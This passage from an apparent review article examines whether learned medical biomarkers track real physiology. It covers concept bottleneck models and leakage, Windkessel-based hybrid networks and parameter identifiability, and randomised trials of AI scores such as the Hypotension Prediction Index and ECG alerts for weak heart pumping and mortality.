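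Their caution is justified, because correlates are easy to find after the fact. A researcher who compares a random score with all 667 of HealthFormer's measurements, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about 33 "significant" correlations by chance. Stricter thresholds fix this, but real correlations can also mislead. Sick people differ from healthy people in many ways, so in a large sample a score that detects illness of any kind will correlate with inflammation, kidney function, weight and much else. Researchers then tend to choose whichever correlate best fits their expectations as the explanation.

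Finding a bodily process that correlates with a model's output is not enough to establish a mechanism. Finzel quotes the physiologist Denis Noble, who says physiological analysis requires understanding how the components of cells, organs and systems interact, and how disease changes those interactions. The potassium score comes close to this standard. Blood potassium affects how quickly heart cells recover, the speed of recovery shapes the T wave, and the counterfactual tracings suggest that the score responds to that shape. Physiologists had worked out the first two links long before anyone trained a network, so researchers only had to establish the last one.

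The remaining test is to change the process and check whether the score changes too. If a potassium score tracks potassium, it should fall within hours when dialysis lowers the level in a patient's blood. Dialysis also removes fluid and alters other salts, so the test is more convincing if the score also falls in patients who take a drug that binds potassium in the gut. Researchers should state the expected change in advance and choose a case in which a rival explanation predicts a different result. The test is harder to interpret for the weak-pumping score because many treatments alter the tracing directly. A pacemaker changes the shape of the QRS complex from the first paced beat, so a sudden change in the score might reflect only the new shape rather than any improvement in the heart.

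## Can known physiology be built into the model from the start?

All of these methods study a model after training. Developers can instead constrain the model beforehand, so that it has to compute its score from quantities physiologists already understand. One design makes the model predict named clinical quantities and compute the diagnosis from those alone. Another has a neural network estimate the parameters of a physiological equation. A third uses a training task based on a known link between two signals. If the constraint works, nobody has to guess afterwards which process the score tracks. Developers still have to check that the quantities inside the model match their names, because sometimes the two don't match.

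### Diagnosis through named quantities

Koh and colleagues introduced the current form of the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Its concept encoder uses the original recording to predict a fixed list of quantities that people understand, and its label predictor computes the diagnosis from that list alone. In a model for knee arthritis, the encoder might predict whether the joint space has narrowed and whether the X-ray shows bone spurs. A radiologist who sees that the encoder has missed a spur can correct the entry, and the label predictor then recomputes the diagnosis.

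The method of training matters a great deal. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of an encoder that the developer has already trained. In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise

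λ × (concept error) + (diagnosis error)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary black box.

The ejection fraction seems made for this design, because it follows exactly from two volumes of the heart's main pumping chamber, the largest in each beat (V_ED) and the smallest (V_ES):

EF = 100 × (V_ED − V_ES) / V_ED

In *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, Han and Kim (2026) trained a network on ultrasound videos to predict the two volumes and compute ejection fraction from them with this formula. They gave it the correct ejection fractions during training, but not the correct volumes. On 1,276 test videos, its average error was 6.89 percentage points, compared with 7.13 when the same encoder predicted ejection fraction directly. But every V_ED it predicted was between 1.6 and 2.0 mL, while the real average was about 92 mL.

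The formula is the cause. It gives an ejection fraction of 50% for volumes of 120 and 60 mL and also for volumes of 1.8 and 0.9 mL, so training did not favour the realistic pair. Unrealistic volumes matter because cardiologists use V_ED itself to judge whether the chamber is enlarged. Ordinary checks can miss the problem. The predicted V_ES still had a correlation of 0.63 with the true value, and in an earlier version of the model the concept error stayed low throughout training because Han and Kim had measured it in normalised units.

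Giving the network the true volumes in millilitres cut the error in end-diastolic volume (V_ED) from 89.8 to 25.8 mL but raised the error in ejection fraction to 7.30 points. The predicted volumes still varied only half as much as the real ones, so very large chambers would look closer to normal than they are.

### When a concept carries hidden information

Han and Kim's concepts carried too little information, but a concept can also carry too much, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model for weak pumping uses the concept "broad QRS", and 40 of 100 patients with a broad QRS have weak pumping. A jointly trained encoder might output 0.95 for those 40 and 0.85 for the other 60. Anyone who reads both numbers as "yes" will find the concept correct in all 100 patients. But the label predictor can use the difference between the numbers to separate the two groups perfectly, although a plain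 "yes" would justify only a 40% risk estimate for each patient.

Parisini and colleagues define this kind of leakage with mutual information, which measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage has occurred if

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where c is the true concept, ĉ the model's version of it and y the diagnosis. Within the group of 100, the true concept is the same for everyone and gives 0 bits of information about the diagnosis, while the leaky version gives 0.97 bits. Information about one concept can leak into another in the same way.

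Leakage makes corrections unsafe. If a cardiologist confirms that one of the 60 patients has a broad QRS and changes the 0.85 to 1, the predicted risk of weak pumping jumps, even though the cardiologist has only agreed with the model. Parisini and colleagues give a cancer example in which treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the tumour grade a pathologist reads from a biopsy cannot show this. A model trained to recommend treatments from biopsy concepts may therefore encode signs of spread within "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrects the grade would also change the hidden information.

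High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a photo classifier that encoded the name of a basketball team within the concept "young", which helped it predict "male". Developers can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The labels are then meaningless, so if the final answers remain accurate, they must rely on information other than the concepts. In these tests, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no leakage in its own design but strong leakage in a published one, LF-CBM, whose label predictor reads continuous concept values.

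The surest remedy is independent training with concepts rounded to yes or no. Rounding discards the decimals, including those that express real uncertainty about a concept. The encoder can still get concepts wrong, and *ReCAP* (2026) points out that a model can reach the correct diagnosis from incorrectly predicted concepts.

*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to judge a bottleneck by its results. The study tested models for diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammatory lung failure, on data from 1,953 intensive-care patients. A bottleneck with 14 concepts, mostly organ-failure scores, did about as well as unconstrained models. Adding eight concepts, such as pneumonia, that a language model had extracted from clinical notes improved the results by 10% to 20%.

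Narain and colleagues argue that the notes reduce leakage because doctors wrote them independently of the study's labels. However, an expert assigned those labels by reading the patients' notes and scan reports. One of the eight concepts was also the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, which comes close to restating the label, much as an antibiotic order did in the first Epic sepsis score.

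Their correction experiment has a similar weakness. Entering the true concept values fixed 24 of the 77 cases that the original bottleneck had missed and 40 of its 46 false alarms. Entering the training patients' average values, which contain no information about the individual patient, fixed 26 of the missed cases and 40 of the false alarms. Narain and colleagues made these changes only in misclassified patients, so any change large enough to flip the answer counted as a correction.

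### Estimating the parameters of an equation

A second design uses an equation that physiologists have already tested. The best-known equation for the arteries is the two-element Windkessel model, named after the air chamber that smoothed the flow of water in old fire pumps. It treats the arteries as a single elastic reservoir, which the heart fills and which drains through the small vessels:

C · dP/dt = Q − P/R

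P is the arterial pressure, Q is the flow from the heart, and R is the resistance of the small vessels. C is the compliance, the extra volume the arteries hold for each unit of extra pressure, so stiff arteries have a low C. In the equation, the volume of blood stored in the arteries changes at the rate blood enters minus the rate it leaves.

In diastole, when the heart is refilling, no blood enters the arteries, so Q = 0 and the equation becomes dP/dt = −P/(RC). Its solution is

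P(t) = P₀ · e^(−t/RC)

The pressure decays exponentially with time constant RC. The curve depends only on the product of resistance and compliance, so two quite different patients can produce the same one:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance R (mmHg·s/mL) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Compliance C (mL/mmHg) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Time constant RC (s) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pressure 0.5 s after it was 100 mmHg | 72 mmHg | 72 mmHg |
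| Flow needed for a mean pressure of 90 mmHg | 5.4 L/min | 3.6 L/min |

Patient 2 has stiffer arteries, narrower small vessels and a heart that pumps a third less blood. A network could fit either patient's diastolic pressure perfectly but still report the other patient's physiology.

Recording the whole beat does not solve the problem if nobody measures the flow. Multiplying R by 1.5 and dividing both C and Q by 1.5 leaves the equation, and therefore the entire pressure wave, unchanged. The same kind of freedom let Han and Kim's volumes shrink to 2 mL. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the available data can determine its value. With pressure alone, the product RC is identifiable, but R and C are not individually identifiable.

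A measurement of flow separates them, because R equals mean pressure divided by mean flow, as *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) notes. Without it, researchers have to rely on assumptions. *Practical Identifiability and Uncertainty Quantification of a Pulsatile Cardiovascular Model* (2017) says that those with only non-invasive arterial measurements must assume something about the heart's output and the pressure in the veins. More detailed equations can make the parameters even harder to separate. A common three-element version splits the resistance in two, and *InVAErt networks* (2023) shows that a rise in one part can be offset by a fall in the other and a change in compliance.

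### Neural networks with an equation inside

Developers often combine the equation with a neural network by adding a penalty to the training loss for any mismatch between the network's predictions and the equation. Training then adjusts R and C along with the network's weights to reduce both this mismatch and the prediction errors.

*A Physiological-Model-Based Neural Network Framework for Blood Pressure Estimation from Photoplethysmography Signals* (Zhang, Fresiello and colleagues, 2025) did this for blood pressure. Photoplethysmography is the optical pulse measurement that smartwatches use. The network received only the rise and fall times of each pulse at the finger, and the penalty used an estimate of the heart's output from a separate blood pressure device. The results come from one healthy volunteer at rest and while cycling. Estimated resistance was close to the reference, with a median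 error of 0.048 mmHg·s/mL. Compliance was off by 0.521 mL/mmHg, a third to a half of the values in the table above. This fits the mathematics, because the flow estimate fixes resistance directly, whereas compliance has to come from the timing and shape of the curve. Both estimates fell as the volunteer worked harder, as expected during exercise.

*Fast and Accurate Inverse Blood Flow Modeling from Minimal Cuff-Pressure Data* (2026) uses a model of eight arteries to estimate resistance and compliance from a single cuff reading. In clinical data, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.951 with systolic pressure near the heart but only 0.847 with the heart's output, which pressure alone does not determine.

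Some hybrid models use the equation only loosely. Gollapalli and Ananthanarayanan (2026), in *A Hybrid Windkessel-Neural Approach for Improved Noninvasive Blood Pressure Monitoring*, report an error about 15% lower with a Windkessel layer than without it. In their version, however, the place of pressure is taken by z, an internal representation of 128 numbers without physical units:

C · dz/dt = −z/R_d − R_p·z + f(z)

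R_d and R_p are two resistances, and f is a neural network that can take any form. The network can therefore learn to cancel the resistance terms, and R and C need not match the actual properties of a patient's arteries. Gollapalli and Ananthanarayanan consider the parameters meaningful because their averages match published values, but individual values can still be wrong, and the parameters sometimes became unstable or infinite. The lower error may reflect only a more flexible network.

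### Training tasks that follow the heartbeat

A developer can also use physiology in a less restrictive way, to choose the model's training tasks. Each heartbeat begins with an electrical impulse, which the ECG records, and the pulse reaches the finger or wrist a fraction of a second later. The delay depends partly on the arteries, because stiff arteries carry the pulse faster. Many training methods treat the ECG and pulse recordings as interchangeable views of one event, and so lose the order of the two signals.

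Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Physiology-Aware Masked Cross-Modal Reconstruction for Biosignal Representation Learning*, built the order into a model called xMAE. They trained it on 9,400 hours of paired recordings from about 2,400 intensive-care patients. For each ten-second sample, the model receives the whole pulse signal, but the researchers hide 80% of the ECG at first and up to 90% later, and the model has to reconstruct the hidden part from the pulse. They hide long stretches because the model could fill in random gaps from the neighbouring ECG. After training, they discard the ECG part of the model and keep the pulse encoder for use with wearable devices.

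This encoder did better than eight others on 15 of 19 tasks. For detecting high blood pressure in a laboratory study, its AUROC was 0.688 and the next best was 0.568. In everyday life the AUROCs were 0.585 and 0.563, which makes both models barely useful there. Comparing two versions of the same model better isolates the effect of the physiological task. When Zhou, Lee and colleagues had the model reconstruct both signals instead of only the ECG, its AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.658 for high blood pressure and from 0.878 to 0.834 for extra heartbeats.

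The researchers measured the delay in the reconstructed ECGs to see whether the model had learned it. The median error was 21.5 milliseconds, less than half that of a model trained to reconstruct both signals. This may not show that the model learned the delay, because the hidden stretches always left at least one complete beat visible and the model may have copied the delay from there. A smartwatch that records only the pulse cannot measure the delay, so the encoder would have to infer it from the pulse's shape. The design encourages a physiological representation but doesn't produce a named quantity that a doctor could check, so researchers would still need probes and the other methods from the previous section.

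### When the built-in physiology is wrong for a patient

An equation that describes most people can be wrong for a particular group. The two-element Windkessel model assumes that arterial compliance is constant and that blood drains into a region of constant pressure. *Arterial pulse wave modeling and analysis for vascular-age studies* notes that researchers usually set this downstream pressure to zero or to the pressure in the right atrium.

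Zero is a reasonable approximation of right atrial pressure in a healthy person, but in some patients with heart failure the pressure may be 20 mmHg. Suppose such a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 90 mmHg and a flow of 90 mL/s. A model that assumes zero will calculate a resistance of 90/90 = 1.0 mmHg·s/mL, but the correct value is (90 − 20)/90 ≈ 0.78. The model's value is 29% too high, and a doctor might conclude that the patient's small vessels are constricted.

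The error is not visible in the pressure curve. Halfway through the fall, the wrong model predicts 89.4 mmHg and the correct one 89.3. The error arose because the equation was wrong for this patient, and the fitted parameter took a wrong value to compensate. Identifiability was not the cause, since the flow was known.

Other modelling assumptions can also fail. In septic shock, doctors often measure pressure in a peripheral artery, where waves reflected from arterial branches distort the pressure decay. *Vascular Decoupling in Septic Shock* explains that the relation τ = RC, where τ is the time constant, holds beat by beat only for pressure measured near the heart, so the study estimated τ over six-minute windows. Gollapalli and Ananthanarayanan treat resistance and compliance as constant over short periods, but acknowledge that this probably fails during exercise or acute stress.

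Developers can add a learned correction for the gap between the equation and reality, but the correction can override the equation. Behrmann, Cervera and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Optical Tissue Properties from Photoplethysmography using Hybrid Amortized Inference*, combined a simulation of light passing through skin with a network that estimates properties such as melanin concentration and blood oxygen. Their simulation ignores movement and assumes fixed skin layers. They corrected it with a simple offset that stays constant throughout each pulse, and warned that a more flexible correction could override the physics. Measuring these tissue properties in living people is invasive, so they tested the method only on simulated signals, and how well the offset works on real skin is still unknown.

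For a concept bottleneck, the equivalent error is a concept list that leaves out what matters in some patients. Narain and colleagues tested both of their ARDS models on 50 new patients with a different ethnic mix and a lower share of ARDS. Their recall figures correspond to 9 missed cases out of 21 with the original 14 concepts and 1 out of 21 with the concepts from the notes. The group is too small to establish the size of the difference.

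### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether a model has to give up accuracy to be interpretable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* that it does not. They trained a network to estimate the probability of 71 standard ECG diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation. A second model uses a smooth curve to convert each probability into a contribution to the risk of structural heart disease. It then adds these to the contributions from seven basic facts, such as age and heart rate, to estimate the overall risk. A doctor can inspect every curve. On 5,442 patients, this model slightly outperformed a black-box network from Columbia University.

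Other comparisons favour the unconstrained model. *ECG-IMN* (2026) describes its network, which shows how much weight it gives each reading in a tracing, as highly competitive with a black box in accuracy.

| Constrained model | Unconstrained model | Measure | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 ECG diagnoses (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) | Columbia network | AUROC, structural heart disease | 0.828 | 0.820 |
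| Two heart volumes (Han and Kim) | Same encoder, direct prediction | Error in ejection fraction, points | 6.89 | 7.13 |
| Two heart volumes (Han and Kim) | Separate video network | Error in ejection fraction, points | 6.89 | 4.81 |
| Weighted readings (*ECG-IMN*) | Convolutional network | AUROC, heart attack | 0.963 | 0.979 |
| Windkessel penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | Standard neural network | Spread of error in diastolic pressure, mmHg | 3.72 | 2.92 |

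The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on the comparison model. Han and Kim's bottleneck model was as accurate as its own encoder but much less accurate than a separate video network. The Columbia network in the first row is a small public model, and the same group has trained another on more than a million recordings. When AUROC is close to 1, a small drop can also hide a large relative increase in errors. The heart attack model's loss of 0.016 means it misranks about 3.7% of patient pairs instead of 2.1%, an increase of nearly 80%.

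Parisini and colleagues maintain that the trade-off is real. Newer bottlenecks represent each concept as several numbers instead of one and often match black boxes in accuracy, which Parisini and colleagues attribute mainly to leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that if the chosen concepts omit something the diagnosis depends on, a bottleneck without leakage has to lose accuracy.

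Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, accepts this premise but rejects the usual remedy of forbidding leakage, which makes models impractical because almost every real list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign if the model still responds correctly when an expert corrects its concepts. Developers can train for this by also minimising the diagnosis error with all concepts set to their true values. The paper adds that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely give a testable definition of the word. It also concedes that leakage may spoil corrections when patients differ from those in the training data, which often happens in hospitals.

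The argument is persuasive for a screening tool used only to decide who gets an ultrasound scan. It does not help someone who wants a physiological explanation, because the leaked part of the score still comes from an unidentified process.

The additive ECG model may depend on leakage. It uses continuous probabilities, and a patient with a 6% estimated probability of thickened heart muscle may differ from one with 2% in ways that no cardiologist would record as a diagnosis. Allowing curved effects instead of straight lines raised the AUROC from 0.808 to 0.828, as expected if small differences in these probabilities matter. Rounding the 71 diagnosis probabilities to yes or no and measuring the drop in AUROC would show whether the model depends on leakage.

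Unconstrained models can also perform better simply because they use more data. Lutsker and colleagues' HealthFormer, which has no built-in physiology, ranked people's risk of stroke much better than an established clinical score, with a C-index 0.17 higher. But such scores use only a handful of measurements, so interpretability alone cannot explain the gap. Training a bottleneck to imitate a black box may close such gaps. *AnyBottle* (2026) takes this approach, but warns that the bottleneck may reproduce the black box's shortcuts under sensible-sounding names.

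## Is proof of benefit enough when the mechanism is unknown?

Most learned biomarkers have no physiology built into them, and for many, nobody has worked out which process they track. A hospital might still want to use such a score if a randomised trial showed that patients did better with it. How much the mechanism matters then depends on whether clinicians use the score to find people who need a test or closer attention, or to decide when to change something in the patient's body.

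### Markers of risk and causes that treatment can change

A marker of risk indicates who is more likely to come to harm, but changing it with treatment changes the risk only if the marker is also a cause. Natriuretic peptide, a hormone released by stretched heart muscle, is a good marker because heart failure patients with high levels die sooner. But the hormone helps the body get rid of salt and water, so removing it from the blood would probably make these patients worse. The heart failure drug sacubitril works partly by slowing the hormone's breakdown.

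Low blood pressure during surgery is a harder case. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 patients are frail, that frailty makes both low blood pressure and kidney injury more likely, and that low blood pressure itself does no harm.

| Patients | With hypotension | Kidney injuries | Without hypotension | Kidney injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 1,800 | 270 (15%) | 1,200 | 180 (15%) |
| Not frail | 1,400 | 42 (3%) | 5,600 | 168 (3%) |
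| All | 3,200 | 312 (9.8%) | 6,800 | 348 (5.1%) |

Kidney injury is almost twice as common in the patients with hypotension, yet a drug that prevented every episode of hypotension would still leave 660 injuries. A researcher would see this by comparing equally frail patients, but hospitals record frailty poorly.

Real data have the same ambiguity. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients* (Runge, Grundmann and Mucha, 2025) found that the odds of kidney injury rose by 3% for every additional 10 mmHg-minutes of hypotension, for example two minutes at 5 mmHg below the threshold. The association held after adjustment for recorded factors, but adjustment cannot cover unrecorded ones. A randomised trial avoids this problem because random assignment spreads frailty about equally between the groups.

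### CAST

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had many premature beats from the heart's lower chambers. The mechanism seemed clear, because a premature beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and doctors were already prescribing them to prevent sudden death.

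The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress premature heartbeats also prevent deaths. The investigators first gave each patient a drug openly and measured its effect with a portable heart monitor. Only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80% were randomised, so the drug was known to improve the biomarker in every one of them. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported on 1,498 patients who received one of two drugs or a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

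The usual explanation is that both drugs slow the heart's electrical impulse by blocking sodium channels. In scarred muscle, a slow impulse can circle back and excite tissue it has already passed, which starts the kind of rhythm the doctors wanted to prevent. The premature beats were apparently more a marker of a damaged heart than a cause of death.

CAST is strong evidence against relying on a plausible mechanism without an outcome trial, but weaker evidence that mechanisms are useless, because the doctors' explanation covered only one of the drugs' effects on the heart. Clinicians run a similar risk if they treat a learned score as a target. For example, a drug that narrows the QRS complex might lower a score for weak pumping without making the heart pump any better.

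### Surgery guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index rests on the same kind of reasoning. It warns of hypotension, which often accompanies kidney injury, so acting on its warnings should protect the kidneys. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, tested this at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. They randomised 958 patients who were at least 65 or had other serious illnesses, and analysed the 917 with complete kidney data. In one group, anaesthetists followed a protocol for giving fluid or drugs that raise blood pressure when the index rose above 80. The other group received their hospital's usual care without the index.

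Moderate-to-severe kidney injury occurred in 28 of 459 patients with the index (6.1%) and 32 of 458 without it (7.0%), a risk ratio of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Complications of any kind were about as common with the index (31.9%) as without it (29.7%), and five patients with the index and four without it died within 30 days. The index's manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, had no part in the trial. Several investigators had received fees from the company for other work, but those fees would be more likely to bias them towards the index than against it.

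*Beyond the numbers*, a commentary on the trial by Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026), argues that hypotension may be mainly a marker of a vulnerable patient, since people with little cardiovascular reserve or a complicated operation are prone to both low pressure and kidney injury. It also points out that the pressure driving blood through the kidney is the arterial pressure minus the pressure in the kidney's veins. Nearly two thirds of the operations in the trial were keyhole procedures, in which surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas, and this can raise the pressure in those veins. If the venous pressure rose from 5 to 15 mmHg in a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 70, the driving pressure would fall from 65 to 55, and the arterial pressure on the monitor would not show it.

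A second possible explanation is that the treatment did some harm as well as some good. In the index group, 89.1% of patients received drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 76.9% in the other group. The median dose of ephedrine, the most common of these drugs, was 30 mg in the index group and 18 mg in the other. These drugs can raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, which does not necessarily improve blood flow to the kidney. Passos and colleagues cite retrospective studies that link higher doses to more kidney injury. But sicker patients need higher doses, so the dose may only be a marker of how sick the patient is.

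The trial may also have changed patients' blood pressure too little to matter. This can't be checked, because Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not record pressures during surgery or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol. Smaller trials did record pressures. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (Felippe, Pinho and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 of them, with 789 patients, and found that the index shortened hypotension by about 16 minutes. The risk ratio for kidney injury was 0.81 (interval 0.48 to 1.36). *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients having abdominal surgery. It also found less hypotension, and an odds ratio for kidney injury of 0.85 (0.64 to 1.13).

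These estimates all lean towards a benefit, and none is precise enough to exclude one. The 917-patient trial was designed to detect a halving of kidney injury from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic. Even if hypotension rather than frailty caused the whole difference in risk in the invented example above, preventing every episode would reduce kidney injury only from 6.6% to 5.1%. Detecting that reliably would take nearly 4,000 patients in each group. The 917-patient trial therefore rules out a large benefit from the index but cannot show that pressure is irrelevant.

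Some evidence also suggests that blood pressure matters when doctors set the target for each patient. In INPRESS, a French trial of 292 high-risk surgical patients, anaesthetists kept systolic pressure within 10% of each patient's normal value in one group. Inflammation with organ dysfunction occurred in 38.1% of that group and 51.7% of the group with standard care. Hypotension is probably a marker in many patients and a cause of harm in some, and doctors cannot distinguish these groups with a fixed threshold of 65 mmHg.

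### Trials in which an unexplained score helped

Several trials of ECG scores have had better results, although nobody can fully explain the scores. Yao and colleagues (2021) randomised 120 primary-care teams in the United States, with 22,641 patients, to receive results from a model that detects weak heart pumping from ECGs or to work as usual. Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed weak pumping in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the results and 1.6% of the other patients.

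Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a different model on 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. Within 30 days, 1.5% of the alert group were newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart, compared with 1.1% of the control group, although doctors ordered ultrasound scans for about 17% of patients in both groups. Among high-risk patients who had a scan, 34.2% had a weakly pumping heart in the alert group and 20.2% in the control group. The alert itself cannot explain this difference, because it gave all these patients the same high-risk label. Cardiologists saw more of the high-risk patients in the alert group (29.3% against 23.5%), and may have helped choose whom to scan.

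Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled these two trials with one in 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria. New diagnoses were 36% more common with screening, or one extra case for every 204 people screened. The certainty of this evidence is rated high in the paper's text but low in its summary table. The lower rating seems more reasonable, because doctors knew which patients had alerts, and in the Nigerian trial every woman in the screening group had an ultrasound scan regardless of her score.

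Diagnosing more patients does not necessarily improve their outcomes. Tsai and colleagues found no difference in deaths within 30 days (4.3% and 4.5%), though drugs for weak heart pumping take longer than that to have much effect. The case for these scores relies on earlier trials in which the drugs prolonged the lives of people with weak pumping. That evidence applies here because an ultrasound scan confirms the condition before treatment starts. A false alarm leads to an extra scan, but the doctor bases treatment on the measured ejection fraction, not the score.

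The most striking result comes from a trial of a model that predicts death from ECGs. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan. For half of them, the doctor received the model's report and a warning if the predicted risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients died, compared with 4.3% of the others (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.99), or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, it was the only randomised trial reviewed to report lower mortality as its primary outcome.

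Lin and colleagues say they do not fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which is the most likely explanation. In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Lin said that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, since doctors would have treated the obviously ill intensively anyway. The score seems to track general severity of illness. It correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score based on vital signs, and in the control group it predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as heart disease.

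The result warrants caution because the upper end of its confidence interval is close to 1 and no other trial has confirmed it yet. Among high-risk patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. That is a larger effect than most heart treatments achieve, and it is probably based on about 20 deaths versus 2. The same doctors treated both groups. If they learned from the alerts to look harder at everyone, the trial underestimated the benefit, but if they moved attention or intensive-care beds from unflagged patients to flagged ones, it overestimated the benefit. Several of the investigators could also profit from sales of the model outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

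A good prediction can still fail to help if few people act on it. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial by Hill and colleagues in which a model selected patients for atrial fibrillation testing at six primary-care sites in England. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 5.63% of high-risk people in the screening group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The figure was 9.41% among high-risk people who had the test, but comparing them with the control group gives weaker evidence because people who accept a test may differ from those who do not.

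*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that, among 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert, cardiac arrest was about half as common when staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours (1.06% against 2.07%). But staff chose whom to reassess, and may have left out patients for whom they expected further treatment to be futile, so the response to the alert may not explain the difference.

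The table compares the randomised trials. A relative effect above 1 is favourable for diagnoses and unfavourable for deaths or injuries.

| Trial | What the score triggered | Outcome | With score | Without score | Relative effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Ultrasound scan, at the doctor's choice | New weak pumping, 90 days | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.32 (1.01 to 1.61) |
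| Tsai and colleagues | Ultrasound scan, at the doctor's choice | New weak pumping, 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.50 (1.11 to 2.03) |
| Lin and colleagues | Reassessment, often intensive care | Death, 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Hill and colleagues | Heart rhythm test | New rhythm diagnosis | 5.63% | 4.93% | 1.15 (0.77 to 1.73) |
| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues | Fluid and drugs to raise pressure | Kidney injury, 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% | 0.89 (0.54 to 1.49) |

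The index is the best understood of these scores because it follows the current blood pressure almost exactly, but its use depends the most on a causal claim. Acting on its alerts helps only if raising the pressure protects the patient. The ECG scores only needed to be markers, because they prompted doctors to look again at the patient, and the doctors could then choose a treatment that suited what they found.

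### The dispute over whether explanations are necessary

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither agreement nor a trend over time. Alex John London made the best-known case against the requirement in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London points out that medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete or mistaken, and that doctors routinely use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium works in bipolar disorder is still uncertain. Careful testing justifies the use of these drugs. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain, some patients will suffer avoidable harm.

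CAST supports London's distrust of mechanisms, and the trial by Lin and colleagues is a fairly direct example of a useful black box. But a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a validation study of a score measures only whether its predictions come true. The Hypotension Prediction Index had an AUROC of about 0.9, yet using it to guide care did not protect kidneys. The equivalent of a drug trial is therefore a trial of care guided by the score. Validated accuracy can replace such a trial when a positive result leads to a confirmatory test and a proven treatment, as with weak pumping of the heart.

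The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, by contrast, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation added after training must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would be the model itself. She also argues that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, an interpretable model can usually be made about as accurate as a black box, so developers should build the interpretable one.

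Blackman and Veerapen reply with a mathematical argument that because interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, the best interpretable model cannot outperform the best model overall. This is true but settles little, because developers can only pick the model that does best on their limited data, not the best possible one. A restriction that rules out shortcuts may therefore lead them to a model that works better on new patients.

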